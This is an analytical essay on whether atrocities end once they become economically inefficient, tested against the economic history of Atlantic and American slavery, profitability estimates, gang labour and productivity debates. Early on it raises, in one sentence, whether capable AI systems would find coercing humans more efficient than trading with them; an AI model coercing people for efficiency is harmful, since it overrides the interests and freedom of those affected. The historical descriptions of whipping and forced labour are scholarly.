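# Do atrocities last when they are economically efficient? The evidence from slavery and abolition

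## The claim that efficiency ends atrocities, and how to test it

Slavery is a system in which one person owns another and takes that person's work by force. It is one form of coerced labour, meaning any work that people do under force or threat, which also includes serfdom, convict labour and some indenture. Slavery was legal and ordinary for most of recorded history, but between 1777 and 1888 governments across the Americas outlawed it. Historians and economists still argue about why. Some give an economic explanation, that slavery ended because it was a wasteful way of getting work done.

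The efficiency claim holds that gross moral wrongs tend to disappear because they are, or eventually become, inefficient. If it is true, growing wealth and better technology will remove a good deal of cruelty without anyone having to become kinder. Otherwise, an atrocity may last as long as it is profitable and nobody stops it. The claim also bears on the treatment of farm animals, the far future, and whether it would be more efficient for capable AI systems to trade with humans than to coerce them. Slavery has a long historical record against which to test the claim.

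### West's argument

Ben West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, set the claim out step by step for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. West had expected the future to be bad, and factory farming was the reason. Americans kill about ten billion farmed land animals a year, against a human population of some 320 million, and most of those animals probably have lives not worth living. Technology had made their lot worse. Chickens once had to go outside some of the time or they would develop vitamin D deficiency. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep them indoors for life, and antibiotics let farmers pack them in until the average bird had 67 square inches, about two-thirds of a sheet of paper. Over lunch in late 2014 an acquaintance, who prefers to stay anonymous, changed West's mind. The argument runs like this:

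1. People are generally lazy rather than evil.
2. So there will be suffering in the future only where it saves people effort.
3. The most efficient solutions to problems do not seem to involve suffering.
4. So, as technology advances, people will move towards solutions without it.
5. People will also go to some small trouble to reduce suffering.
6. Technology will shrink the trouble they have to take.
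7. So the future will contain less net suffering.
8. So the future will be good.

"Lazy" here means that people take the easiest route to what they want and don't much care who suffers along the way. On this account, factory farming exists because it is currently the easiest way to get food that tastes good. Once meat grown without a conscious animal costs less, people will switch to it without having to care more about suffering, much as they replaced horses and mules with cars and trucks. West treats slavery in the same way. Ploughing a field or harvesting cocoa doesn't require consciousness, so a robot that does the job more cheaply removes the reason for enslaving anyone. West adds that something like this arguably happened in the United States, where industrialisation meant that a large part of the country no longer needed slavery to create wealth, "and therefore slavery was outlawed".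 The claim about robots is a forecast, but historians can check the claim about industrialisation.

Several readers objected to the essay. One doubted the first step, citing torture for religious reasons; West answered that a desire for power explains such cases better than a taste for suffering. Another thought "greedy" a better word than "lazy", since it took work to rebuild chicken housing so that each bird got even less space. That correction matters for slavery too, because laziness doesn't explain why people fitted out slave ships. The last step looks the weakest, because a future with less suffering than the present could still be bad, and West defended it only by assuming that steady improvement must eventually make the future good. The history of slavery can't settle that question, but it offers some evidence on steps two to six.

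*Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering* (Jim Buhler, 2023) separates two arguments in those steps. The first is that efficient methods happen to be kinder, so people will adopt them for their own reasons. The second is that kindness comes to require less sacrifice, so people who already care a little will act on that concern more often. Buhler rejects the first argument for the long-run future. He argues that victims were inefficient because of their physical limits, not their suffering, so future minds might be both useful and miserable. He tentatively accepts the second argument but calls it "pretty weak on its own".

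The two arguments imply different historical evidence. If efficient methods happen to be kinder, slave owners should have given up slavery once something else paid better, without any need for campaigners. If efficiency only makes kindness less of a sacrifice, somebody still has to want to be kind, and abolition should come from people who object to slavery on moral grounds, at a time when they have little to lose by ending it. West gives the example of chocolate. A small fraction of shoppers seek out slave-free chocolate and no comparable group seeks out the slave-made kind, so a fall in the price of machine harvesting should shift the market towards slave-free chocolate. A society that gave up a lucrative slave system at heavy cost to itself would fit neither argument.

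### Three meanings of "efficient"

Much of the quarrel over slavery and efficiency comes from people using one word for different things.

A practice is *privately profitable* if it returns more to those who control it than their money would earn elsewhere. A planter who compares the return on buying a slave with the return on a railway share is considering only private profitability.

*Productive efficiency* means more output from the same land, labour and capital, whatever the workers suffer. Economists measure it with an index of total factor productivity. Thayer Watkins, in *Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's Time on the Cross*, gives the version that those two economic historians used in their 1974 book on American slavery:

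G = (Q/L)^a × (Q/K)^b × (Q/T)^c

Q is the harvest, L the labour, K the physical capital such as tools and machines, and T the land. The exponents a, b and c reflect the share of production that goes to pay for each input. Suppose an overseer drives the same ten people to bring in a fifth more cotton from the same land with the same tools. Q rises by a fifth while L stays at ten and K and T don't change, so G also rises by a fifth, with no adjustment for what the ten people went through.

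*Social efficiency* means that total gains exceed total costs, with the victims' costs in the sum.

A hypothetical example shows how slavery can be privately profitable but socially inefficient. An owner gains 100 a year more from holding one person in slavery than the same money would have earned in another business. The enslaved person loses the equivalent of 300 a year through exhaustion, injury, fear, separation from family and the loss of any say over their own life. Slavery is privately profitable here because the owner is 100 better off, but it is socially inefficient because the two people together are 200 worse off. Its productive efficiency remains unknown until someone compares the harvest with what free workers would have produced from the same inputs. If the enslaved person had lost exactly 100, slavery would still have been theft, but it would have transferred welfare to the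 owner without reducing the total.

Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, offer a real counterpart. By their estimates, an enslaved person in the American South in 1860 produced about $60 of agricultural labour income a year and bore costs of $420, so each year of one person's enslavement destroyed $360 of value. The $420 is a rough figure based on what people typically demand for taking on a risk of death, which is used as a proxy for the loss of freedom. A much narrower estimate, based only on the premium that landowners offered freed people to return to intensive "gang" work on the plantations, still exceeds $100. Hornbeck and Logan criticise earlier scholars for largely confusing the "business of slavery" with the "economics of slavery".

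Jeffrey Rogers Hummel makes a similar complaint in an entry for Econlib, an online economics library. He says writers have often concluded that slavery was either both profitable and efficient or neither, although piracy, monopoly and government subsidy all enrich individuals without any net benefit to the economy. Conversable Economist's *How Slavery Held Back Growth* (2026) makes the same point with organised crime. A criminal empire's turnover and its leaders' palatial houses don't show that it benefits the local economy, because they don't account for the payoffs, the higher prices and the threat of violence to everyone else.

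West's lazy person, who chooses the easiest method, is the farmer or the planter, and the easiest method is the one that costs *them* least. The mechanism behind the efficiency claim therefore depends on private profitability. The enslaved person's 300 doesn't affect the owner's choice unless it affects the owner's profits, for instance because the victim escapes, rebels, buys freedom or wins allies who can change the law. Showing that slavery was socially inefficient, however convincingly, therefore falls far short of explaining why it ended.

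### What would count against the claim

Any practice can be efficient or inefficient, and it can end or persist, which gives four combinations.

| | The practice ended | The practice persisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Inefficient** | Fits the claim, provided that the inefficiency did the ending | Counts against the claim: waste was not enough to end it |
| **Efficient** | Counts against the claim: something other than inefficiency ended it | Fits the idea that efficiency decides what survives, but gives no comfort to the victims |

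The mules belong in the top left, because they became a costly way to pull things and farmers stopped using them. Factory farming has belonged in the bottom right since vitamins and antibiotics arrived, and it is a problem for West's argument. The efficiency claim has two parts: wrongs are or become inefficient, and inefficiency then ends them. A profitable cruelty that continues is consistent with the second part but counts against the first, at least until a cheaper substitute appears. Cases in the other two cells count more directly against the claim. A wasteful practice that survives for generations shows that inefficiency can be too weak to end a wrong, and a lucrative one that ends shows that something other than inefficiency can end it.

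Whether a case supports the claim depends on which meaning of "efficient" is used. The slavery in the toy example is efficient for the owner but inefficient for society. If it ends, a careless defender of the claim can use society's measure and count the case as a success. But owners act on their own measure, and by that measure the case counts against the claim.

The efficiency claim is also hard to test if it doesn't specify when an atrocity should end. Everything in the left-hand column of the table was once in the right-hand column. Slavery in the area that became the United States lasted from the arrival of Africans in Virginia in 1619 until 1865, and a claim that it would end "eventually" would have been consistent with another two centuries of it. A fair test must establish whether slavery stopped being profitable before it ended and, if so, how long it continued afterwards.

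The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises made the claim in a form that shows how it can become untestable. Adam Smith thought that free workers cost less than slaves for the work they do. In *Human Action*, Mises went further, writing that slave labour could at no time and in no place compete with free labour, and that "its unprofitability sealed its doom in the market economy". Yet a few paragraphs later he granted that the free market could not have abolished plantation slavery or east European serfdom, because political institutions sheltered both from competition. He wrote that political action abolished them, under the influence of laissez-faire ideas. If every slave system that lasted was sheltered from competition, no system's survival can count as evidence against the theory, and the interesting question becomes who provides that protection and what removes it.

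One case can't prove or refute the claim that efficiency ends atrocities, partly because the claim is about a tendency. West argued against Buhler in 2023 that a single instance of suffering turning out to be useful is not enough, and that a critic has to show that this holds in general. Buhler replied that he was defending a weaker claim, that there is no reason to expect progress and gentler methods to go together by default. The same standard applies to West's own example, since one abolition that followed industrialisation would not establish that industrialisation ends slavery.

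A slave system may also face falling prices, a rebellion and a petition campaign in the same decade, and the order of events alone won't show which mattered. Moral concern can even cause the economic change. One of West's readers suggested that people who worry about farmed animals started the push for cultured meat. If so, the cheap humane technology is a product of moral concern and can hardly be an alternative to it.

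The abolitions also influenced one another, so a dozen of them provide far fewer than a dozen independent tests of the claim. According to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative, Brazilian reformers forced a clampdown on the illegal slave trade in 1850 with the help of a British naval blockade of Rio de Janeiro, and Spain moved decisively against the trade to Cuba in 1867, after emancipation in the United States.

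### A short chronology of Atlantic slavery

David Eltis (2007), in *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, calls the trade the largest long-distance coerced movement of people in history. According to the US National Endowment for the Humanities, slavers forced some 12.5 million Africans aboard ships bound for the Americas, and about 10.7 million survived the crossing. Boston University's *Global African Diaspora of Slave Origin* (2023) estimates that the trade grew over nearly three centuries from 13,363 captives in 1501–1525 to a peak of just over two million in 1776–1800. It then fell slowly. Ships took another 1.77 million people between 1826 and 1850, decades after Britain and the United States had banned the trade, and 31 percent of all the captives left Africa after 1800.

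Ending the trade and ending slavery were separate steps, often a generation or more apart. Most of the dates here come from Watkins.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1777–1804 | Northern US states act: Vermont prohibits slavery (1777); Pennsylvania (1780), New York (1799) and New Jersey (1804) begin gradual emancipation |
| 1794 | France abolishes slavery in all its territories; Napoleon repeals the law in 1802 |
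| 1804 | Haiti, formerly the French colony of Saint-Domingue, becomes independent and free of slavery |
| 1807 | Britain and the United States ban the slave trade, the US ban taking effect on 1 January 1808 |
| 1823–1854 | Spanish American republics abolish slavery, among them Chile (1823), Mexico (1829), Peru and Venezuela (both 1854) |
| 1833–1838 | Britain passes its emancipation act (1833), which takes effect in 1834; full freedom follows in 1838 |
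| 1848 | France abolishes slavery for the second time; Denmark frees the slaves in its colonies |
| 1850 | Brazil suppresses the illegal slave trade |
| 1863 | The Netherlands frees the slaves in its colonies |
| 1865 | The Thirteenth Amendment abolishes slavery in the United States after the Civil War |
| 1867 | Spain ends the slave trade to Cuba |
| 1886 | Slavery ends in Cuba |
| 1888 | Slavery ends in Brazil |

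Some of these dates make abolition look simpler than it was. The Clements Library's *Timeline of Emancipation* records that Britain's act bound former slaves to a further term of service and paid their former owners £20 million in compensation. In the United States, Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 left slavery legal in parts of the country until the amendment of 1865.

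## Did slavery pay the people who owned slaves?

Until the late 1950s, many historians assumed that slavery was no longer profitable for slave owners by the end. Ulrich Bonnell Phillips argued in 1905 that it had become a burden to the last generation of cotton planters. He thought Black workers were incompetent without close supervision, and believed that planters kept a losing business going to preserve racial peace. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, calls Phillips a racist and an apologist for slavery, but also a distinguished professional in his time. In 1929 Charles Ramsdell argued that slavery was close to the natural limits of its expansion and would have died out by itself in "a little while – perhaps a generation, probably less", a view that made the Civil War seem a tragic waste.

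The efficiency claim needs something like this story to be true, since otherwise the war ended a practice that still paid.

Phillips compared slave prices with the price of raw cotton. From 1815 onwards slave prices rose faster, so a planter in 1860 had to sell far more cotton to buy one slave than a planter in 1815 did. Phillips concluded that buying slaves no longer made business sense, and attributed the high prices to speculation and planters' desire for status.

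Fogel and Engerman's *Time on the Cross* (1974) showed that this inference holds only if upkeep costs nothing and each worker's output never changes. It cites an estimate that output per worker grew by 0.79 percent a year between 1800 and 1840, while the trend price of cotton fell by 0.71 percent a year. Over forty years, those rates would cut the price by a quarter and raise output per worker by more than a third, leaving cotton revenue per worker slightly higher than at the start. Higher slave prices would still have lowered the return on buying a slave, but Phillips never calculated that return, and it could have fallen for decades and still been good.

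### Pricing a person as a capital asset

Alfred Conrad and John Meyer, two economists, did the calculation in a paper that they presented in 1957 and published in 1958. They treated the purchase of a slave like the purchase of a machine or a bond, where the buyer pays once and then receives income for years. Money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand, because money in hand can earn interest, so the buyer discounts each future year's income. When the income is the same every year, the sum comes to:

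P = (R / i) × [1 − 1/(1 + i)^n]

P is the price, R is the yearly income after upkeep, n is the number of years and i is the yearly rate of return. R leaves out the enslaved person's losses.

Historians know what slaves cost much better than they know what slaveholding returned, so Conrad and Meyer calculated the return from the purchase price and the yearly income. They solved for the interest rate at which the future income was worth the price paid. For example, if a field hand brought in $100 a year above upkeep for 30 years, a planter who paid $1,376 would earn about 6 percent a year, and one who paid $943 would earn about 10 percent.

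Their slave prices were Phillips's own. For a male field hand in the late 1840s they took a price of $925, cotton at 8 cents a pound and upkeep of $20.50 a year. The cost of land and equipment, and the harvest, depended on where the planter farmed. Fogel and Engerman set out the results:

| Land | Land and equipment per hand | Bales of cotton per hand | Return on a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn land in the Upper South | $350 | 3.0 | 3.9% |
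| Average for the South | $450 | 3.75 | 5.2% |
| Somewhat better than average | $675 | 4.5 | 7.0% |
| Best land, such as the Mississippi floodplain | $775 | 7.0 | 12.0% |

Conrad and Meyer took 6 percent as the going rate on other investments. They estimated that the return on a man was slightly below that on land of average quality or worn land. They put the return on a woman at 7.1 to 8.1 percent on land of average quality, because her owner also owned her children. For men and women together, planters earned about 6.4 percent on land of average quality and 5.8 percent on worn land.

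That last figure depended on a market for people. Planters on exhausted soil in the older states could raise enslaved children and sell them to the cotton frontier, where their labour was worth more. Sutch estimates that an enslaved teenager in Maryland in 1850 had a 12 to 16 percent chance of being sold to a trader before 1860.

### What the corrections did to the figure

Conrad and Meyer had built their estimate from secondary sources, and for two decades other economists went through it item by item.

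Conrad and Meyer's benchmark was what capital would have earned in a South without slavery, which they approximated with the interest on short-term loans. Yasuba and Evans each objected that a private investor can only choose among investments that exist. Safe short-term loans are also an easy benchmark to beat. According to Fogel and Engerman, railways and manufacturing paid 30 to 60 percent more than such loans, or roughly 8 to 10 percent if the loans paid 6 percent. By that standard, Conrad and Meyer's 1958 results for average land look poor.

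Conrad and Meyer's figures for women needed larger corrections. Noel Butlin pointed out that too many infants and children died for mothers to have averaged ten who lived to eighteen. The true average was probably below five. Conrad and Meyer had also left out the cost of feeding the children who died young, and had overlooked that some mothers would die before the end of their childbearing years. Butlin's corrections cut the return on women to 4.5 percent. Taken alone, that would have given considerable support to Phillips's claim that slavery was generally unprofitable.

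But Conrad and Meyer had also underestimated output. Foust and Swan, using a sample of some 5,000 Southern farms from the 1860 census, estimated the harvest at 5.75 bales per hand, 53 percent above the 1958 figure. Their estimated return was one percentage point higher than Conrad and Meyer's for average land, before counting any income from children. Fogel and Engerman estimated 6.9 bales, counting other crops at their value in cotton, though they also tripled the estimated cost of upkeep to $61. The most prominent dissenter, Edward Saraydar, assumed smaller harvests and higher upkeep costs and calculated a return of between zero and 1.5 percent. Sutch, who wrote one of the replies in 1965, reports that later work has rejected that result.

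Evans (1962), in *The Economics of American Negro Slavery*, avoided most of these disputes by using hire fees instead of crop income. Owners often rented slaves out by the year, and the person who hired them paid for food, clothing and shelter, so the hire fee is close to a direct measure of R. Evans collected about 6,600 such fees from 1830 to 1860. In the Lower South in 1846–50, a year's hire averaged $168 and a slave cost $926, which gives a return of 17 percent after accounting for deaths. His estimates for the Upper and Lower South ranged from 9.5 to 18.5 percent.

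Those returns are too high. Brokers took about 7.5 percent of the hiring fee, owners usually paid for medical insurance, and slaves earned nothing for their owners between hirers. Fogel and Engerman allowed $3 for insurance and 5 percent of the year for time between hirers, so an owner would have kept about $144 of the $168. After also adjusting for the many hires in Evans's data that were in towns, where people died younger, and evening out swings in what buyers would pay for a given income, they estimated a return of about 10 percent.

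Recent summaries differ slightly on the rate of return. Hummel's Econlib entry gives an average of 8 to 10 percent, while Sutch thinks the best guess for the South as a whole is between 6 and 8. At 6 percent, slaveholding was a mediocre investment by the standard of railways, but it was far from failing. The evidence against Phillips is stronger than the spread of estimates suggests, because Evans calculated that the hire fees would have to be wrong by more than half before the return fell to the level Phillips had supposed.

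The same returns are evidence against the idea that planters held slaves at a loss for the sake of prestige. If planters had paid extra for status, slave prices would have exceeded the value of the work, and the return on the work alone would have been below normal, but it wasn't. There is no sign that planters gave up much income for the standing and power that came with owning people, though they may well have enjoyed both.

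All of these figures describe what a buyer could reasonably expect at the time of purchase, not what owners actually received. A planter who bought a man in 1850 expecting thirty years of work got fifteen, because the man was freed in 1865.

### Why falling profits would not have freed anyone

Sutch notes with some surprise that Conrad and Meyer's critics and defenders agreed from the beginning that profitability could not show whether slavery would last. This was because slaves had a market price, which could change.

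Suppose cotton prices had slumped, so that an enslaved field hand brought in $60 a year instead of $100. Discounted at 10 percent, thirty years of that income would be worth $566 instead of $943, a loss of $377 for the current owner. The next buyer would pay $566, still earn 10 percent, and have no reason to free the man. A slump would therefore have made planters poorer without making slaves a bad investment for new buyers.

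Competition between buyers also explains why the measured returns look ordinary. If slaves had returned 15 percent and railways 8, investors would have bid up the price of slaves until the returns were equal. The extra profit from slavery went to people who already owned slaves when prices rose, or who raised them for less than their market price. Wahl's *Slavery in the United States* puts the market value of the country's nearly four million slaves in 1860 at close to $4 billion.

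A better test of whether slavery was dying is whether owners still gained by raising enslaved children. An owner paid for years of food and clothing before a child's work brought in any money. If the price of an adult had fallen below the cost of raising one and looked likely to stay there, owners would have wanted to stop raising children. Fogel and Engerman suggest they could have done this by freeing people or preventing births.

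The records of dead planters' estates, which list slaves with their ages and valuations, are evidence that slavery was not dying out economically. On average, enslaved children cost their owners more than they earned until about the age of nine. After that they brought in a surplus, which peaked at around thirty-five. Prices peaked earlier, at twenty-seven, because the buyer of an older worker got fewer years of work. Even a newborn had a price, about $30 in Fogel and Engerman's calculations, and from 1810 onwards that price was clearly more than the pregnancy had cost the owner in lost work and care. Births therefore made owners richer, which would not have happened if slavery had been close to economic extinction.

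A fall in the value of enslaved labour is therefore not enough to support an efficiency argument based on owners' self-interest. Enslaved labour could become much less valuable, and slower to yield a profit than some new machine, and still be worth owning at a lower price. Losses alone would have ended slavery only if the work had been worth so little that it barely covered the worker's keep.

### Slave prices as forecasts

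The price of an enslaved twenty-year-old reflected what buyers expected over the next few decades, including how the cotton market would do, how long the person would live, and whether the law would continue to recognise the purchase.

Comparing prices with hire fees separates the forecast from current earnings, because someone who hired a slave for a year paid only for that year's work. Dividing the price by the yearly hire fee gives the number of years' earnings that a buyer would pay up front. Fogel and Engerman used this ratio as an index of slaveholders' optimism. The ratios below come from Evans's five-year averages and omit 1836–40, for which he had figures from only one region.

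| Period | Upper South: price | Upper South: price ÷ hire | Lower South: price | Lower South: price ÷ hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830–35 | $521 | 8.4 | $948 | 7.5 |
| 1841–45 | $529 | 6.4 | $722 | 5.0 |
| 1846–50 | $709 | 7.2 | $926 | 5.5 |
| 1851–55 | $935 | 6.6 | $1,240 | 7.4 |
| 1856–60 | $1,294 | 9.1 | $1,658 | 8.4 |

Low slave prices explain why Evans found the highest return, 18.5 percent, in the worst years for business, a result the historian Thomas Govan had mocked. During the depression of the early 1840s, pessimistic buyers in the Lower South would pay only five years' hire for a slave. Anyone who bought at those prices stood to do very well if earnings held up.

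In both regions, slave prices were higher relative to annual hire rates in the late 1850s than in the early 1830s. This ratio should have been falling if planters had shared Ramsdell's view that slavery would last at most another generation. Fogel and Engerman projected that, without the war, slave prices would have risen by more than 50 percent by 1890. That projection is much less certain than the ratios because it depends on guesses about thirty years of world demand for cotton.

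Optimism can be mistaken, and Phillips had blamed the high prices on speculation. Hire fees can partly test this. Someone who hires a slave for a year cannot resell him at a profit, so a speculative bubble should raise prices but not hire fees. In the Lower South, hire fees rose by 37 percent between the early 1840s and the late 1850s, from $143 to $196.50, so enslaved labour was earning more. Prices more than doubled over the same period, however, so well under half of the increase came from current earnings. The rest came from buyers' willingness to pay more for future earnings. Some of that may have been speculation, but buyers would not have paid such prices if they had expected their property to become worthless.

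The average price of a slave man in New Orleans then fell from $1,381 in 1861 to $1,116 in 1862, the year Union forces captured the city. Charles Calomiris and Jonathan Pritchett had studied New Orleans prices around secession to find out whether buyers feared political or economic events. In *Comment*, a reply to their work, Hallwood (2017) interpreted the fall in prices in the first months of the war as a sign that people doubted the Confederacy would last. Other researchers had drawn the same conclusion from the falling prices of gold bonds and cotton bonds. In Hallwood's model, a slave is an asset whose value depends on who would win the war, how quickly, and whether owners would be compensated for emancipation.

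The present-value formula shows how fear of emancipation would lower prices. At 10 percent, the field hand who earns $100 a year is worth $943. If freedom without compensation were certain to come in five years, a buyer would pay only $379. A buyer who saw a one-in-three chance of that would pay about $755, a fifth less than before and close to the fall in New Orleans. The one-in-three chance is invented, and the war also prevented planters from shipping their cotton, which would have lowered prices even if nobody expected emancipation. Hire fees from the same months would help separate the two causes, because fear of emancipation in five years should hardly affect the price of a year's work. Either way, the shock came from war and secession, and Evans's averages for the 1850s show no sign that slaveholding was failing on its own.

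### Slavery in cities and factories

West explains American abolition by arguing that industrialisation removed the need for slaves. An older argument similarly held that slavery suited plantations but could not survive in towns. It offered an explanation for why the slave population of Southern cities shrank relative to that of the countryside in the decades before the Civil War.

Claudia Goldin, whose research Fogel and Engerman drew on, explained the movement of slaves out of the cities by how strongly buyers reacted to price. She estimated that from 1820 to 1860, a 10 percent rise in the price of slaves reduced demand for them by about 1 percent in the countryside and about 10 percent in the cities. City employers could hire free workers instead, many of them immigrants, while planters had no good substitute. In her account, when cotton boomed and slave prices rose, city owners sold slaves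 because planters outbid them, not because slaves were useless in the cities.

Evidence from individual cities supports this, though unevenly. Richmond was the most industrial city in the South and received few immigrants. Its slaves were, on average, more skilled than those in other cities, and demand for them grew by roughly 4 percent a year in every decade from the 1820s to the 1850s, faster than in the country as a whole. Wahl also counts industrial enterprises among the businesses that gained from slavery, along with insurance companies and cotton buyers. Ironmasters and tobacco manufacturers could use coerced workers as planters did, and a growing factory sector could have given slaveholders somewhere else to make people work if cotton had failed.

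Baltimore fits West's account better. Immigrants arrived in large numbers, free labour became cheaper relative to slaves, and by the 1850s demand for slaves in the city was shrinking by half a percent a year. Cheap substitutes reduced slavery there, but as slave prices rose, owners sold the men and kept the women who worked as domestic servants. According to Ralph Clayton's figures, which Sutch cites, traders had bought from local owners about 80 percent of the slaves shipped from the city. Many of these people were taken to New Orleans and sold again at auction, so a substitute that ends slavery in one city may only move it to places where buyers will still pay for slaves.

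### What economic historians concluded

By the 1990s economic historians had largely stopped arguing about whether slavery was profitable for slave owners. For *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians?*, Whaples (1995) mailed a questionnaire to 178 randomly selected members of the Economic History Association. Among those who answered, 93 percent of the economists and 90 percent of the historians generally disagreed that plantation owners kept slavery going irrationally, through blindness or indifference to their own economic interests. Similarly, 98 percent of the economists and 95 percent of the historians generally disagreed that the slave system was economically moribund on the eve of the Civil War. Few other questions in the survey produced similar agreement.

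The respondents disagreed much more about whether slave farms were more efficient than free ones. 28 percent of the economists and 35 percent of the historians generally rejected the idea. Rates of return can't show which farms were more efficient, because slave prices adjusted to the income slaves produced for their owners.

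## How coercion raised output, and when it pays

Fogel and Engerman used the 1860 census to compare harvests on slave and free farms, and concluded that slave farms got considerably more from their inputs. This matters to the efficiency claim because owners had a selfish reason to end slavery if free workers cost less, as Adam Smith thought, but not if force got more out of people than wages did.

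### Work in gangs

A gang was a group of slaves who did one job together at a pace that a driver enforced. Drivers were often slaves themselves. The system needed numbers, and Fogel and Engerman associate it with plantations of about sixteen slaves or more. In their description, planting cotton took five kinds of worker, who crossed the field one behind another:

1. Ploughmen turned the soil into ridges.
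2. Harrowers broke up the clods.
3. Drillers made holes for the seed at fixed distances.
4. Droppers put the seed in.
5. Rakers covered it over.

Planters put strong, quick people at the front of a gang, and everyone behind had to keep up or visibly fall back. During weeding, hoe hands chopped out the weeds and surplus cotton shoots, and a plough gang followed to stir the soil along the rows, so a slow hoe hand held up the ploughs. Parman's lecture slides, *American Economic History* (2012), list this tension within and between gangs among the possible sources of the gangs' higher output, along with matching people to tasks by ability.

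The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted saw nearly two hundred enslaved workers cross a field in the Mississippi Valley in parallel lines, without pausing or looking up even when he and other riders charged past. Olmstead and Rhode (2015) point out in *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?* that a driver was threatening the workers with a whip. Fogel later estimated that a slave in a gang produced as much in 35 minutes as a farmer using traditional methods did in an hour, or about 70 percent more per hour. He ranked the gang system alongside the blast furnace and electricity as an innovation.

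Olmstead and Rhode think comparing plantations with modern industry is more misleading than helpful. Excluding the slaves themselves, land and buildings made up 87 percent of the capital on cotton plantations with fifty or more slaves, while implements and draught animals made up 7 percent. As output grew, machinery and animal power per worker rose steeply on free farms, but on slave farms it rose a little and then fell. The division of labour also broke down in September and October, the busiest time of year, when nearly every able-bodied person, including carpenters and house servants, went out to pick. Big planters got more cotton mostly by making more people work and making them work faster.

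### The productivity index and its critics

With northern farms set at 100, Parman gives these figures for G, Fogel and Engerman's index of total factor productivity, in 1860:

| Southern farms | Old South | New South |
|---|---|---|
| 51 or more slaves | 135.1 | 154.7 |
| All slave farms | 118.9 | 153.1 |
| All farms, slave and free | 116.2 | 144.7 |

The Old South is the older states near the Atlantic coast, and the New South is the cotton frontier further west. The figure of 118.9 means slave farms in the Old South produced about 19 percent more than northern farms would have with the same inputs. Fogel and Engerman put the advantage at 35 percent across the whole South.

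The historian Thomas Haskell objected in The New York Review of Books that the index can't support such a conclusion. Farms grow different crops, which can only be added together by using their prices, so Q is an amount of money. If the price of cotton rose from 8 cents a pound to 10, a farm that grew only cotton would look 25 percent more efficient without producing any more. Northern farmers couldn't grow cotton, so a comparison between regions partly measures the climate and English mills' demand for cotton.

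Comparing farms within the South removes some of this problem, since small farmers there could also grow cotton and sell it at the same price. Large slave farms were still more efficient in this comparison. But the economic historian Gavin Wright argued that the crop mix also explained much of this gap. A family without slaves usually grew its own food first, because a bad cotton year could ruin it, and planted cotton on the remaining land. Large planters put a bigger share of their effort into cotton, which was selling very well in 1860. Fogel and Engerman's side can answer that planters specialised in cotton because gangs gave them their greatest advantage there. Under both accounts, big slave farms would grow more cotton and look more efficient, so the correlation alone doesn't show which is right.

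The census also recorded an unusual harvest. *The Effect of the 1859 Crop Year Upon Relative Productivity* attributes more than 20 percent of the growth in cotton output between 1849 and 1859 to differences between the two seasons. The New South had a much better cotton year in 1859 than in 1849, while the Old South had a relatively poor one. Weather therefore explains some of the gap between 153.1 and 118.9. It is a weaker explanation for the gap between large and small farms in the same district, though the farms that had planted the most cotton would benefit most from a good season.

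In *Slavery* (2012), a reprint of their 1974 review of *Time on the Cross*, Paul David and Peter Temin objected that the index counts workers rather than hours worked. The South has a longer growing season than the North, so slaves might have produced more per year simply because they worked more of the year. Olmstead and Rhode searched about 800 slave narratives and oral histories for working hours. Roughly a quarter gave both a starting and a finishing time, and 90 percent of those described a day that ran from sunrise to sunset or close to it. Northern farmers surely followed the sun as well, so this doesn't show who worked longer over the year. Fogel later replied with estimates that slaves worked about 2,800 hours a year, roughly a tenth less than northern farmers. If that is right, the extra output came from the pace of the work.

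The labour of women and children is harder to measure. Enslaved women routinely worked in the fields, as did many children, while women on free farms did much more of their work in the house. To get one figure for labour, economists count each person as a fraction of an adult man. Ten men and ten women make 15 workers if a woman counts as half a man, and 16.7 if she counts as two-thirds. For the same harvest, output per worker is then 11 percent higher under the lower weight. Olmstead and Rhode cite Wright's finding that the comparison between slave and free farms is sensitive to these weights, and that the value placed on land is a further problem. If the census undervalued rich soil, some of the output attributed to the plantation's management would actually be due to the soil.

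Fogel and Engerman at first attributed much of slave farms' advantage to rewards such as extra pay. The economist Stefano Fenoaltea pointed out in 1981 that this couldn't be right. The blog post *output inefficiency* (2019) summarises his argument that rewards can't explain an advantage only slave farms had, because employers of free workers could offer money too. Force was the only method available to slave owners but not to those employers. Fogel and Engerman moved towards explaining the advantage by the gang system. After emancipation, women and children withdrew from the fields, and freed people mostly refused gang work even for higher pay.

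David and Temin's more fundamental objection was that none of this should be called efficiency, because G leaves out what the slaves lost. A planter deciding whether to free his workers would have ignored that loss too. If he freed them, he would have lost the pace of gang work and much of the women's and children's labour.

### Why pickers picked four times as much

The index covers only one year, but picking rates can be tracked over decades because planters weighed each person's cotton at the end of the day and often recorded the weight. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) uses such records from 142 plantations, covering 509 crop years. The average amount one person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, or about 2.3 percent a year. By the 1850s the average was around 100 pounds.

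The historian Edward Baptist attributes the rise to torture. In his account, an overseer set each person a target by weight, checked the basket every evening, whipped those who fell short, and raised the target once people had learned to meet it. This threat, he argues, forced pickers to find faster ways to use their hands. In *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"*, Baptist (2015) defended this argument against the sociologist John Clegg, who had drawn on Olmstead and Rhode.

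Olmstead and Rhode credit new varieties of cotton, which planters bred and spread across the South in these decades. Varieties from Mexico had larger bolls that opened wider, so a picker got more cotton with each movement of the hand. In *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018), they also accuse Baptist and two other historians of mishandling evidence in ways that affected their main conclusions.

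Everyone in this dispute agrees that overseers whipped people. But overseers already had whips in 1801, so Baptist's explanation requires whipping to have become more effective year after year for sixty years. Planters could monitor individuals closely. Thomas Affleck of Mississippi began selling printed account books in 1847 with space for the pounds each slave picked every day, and according to one source he sold two or three thousand a year. Slaves feared that their owners would raise their tasks if they worked harder, and Baptist thinks the system worked this way.

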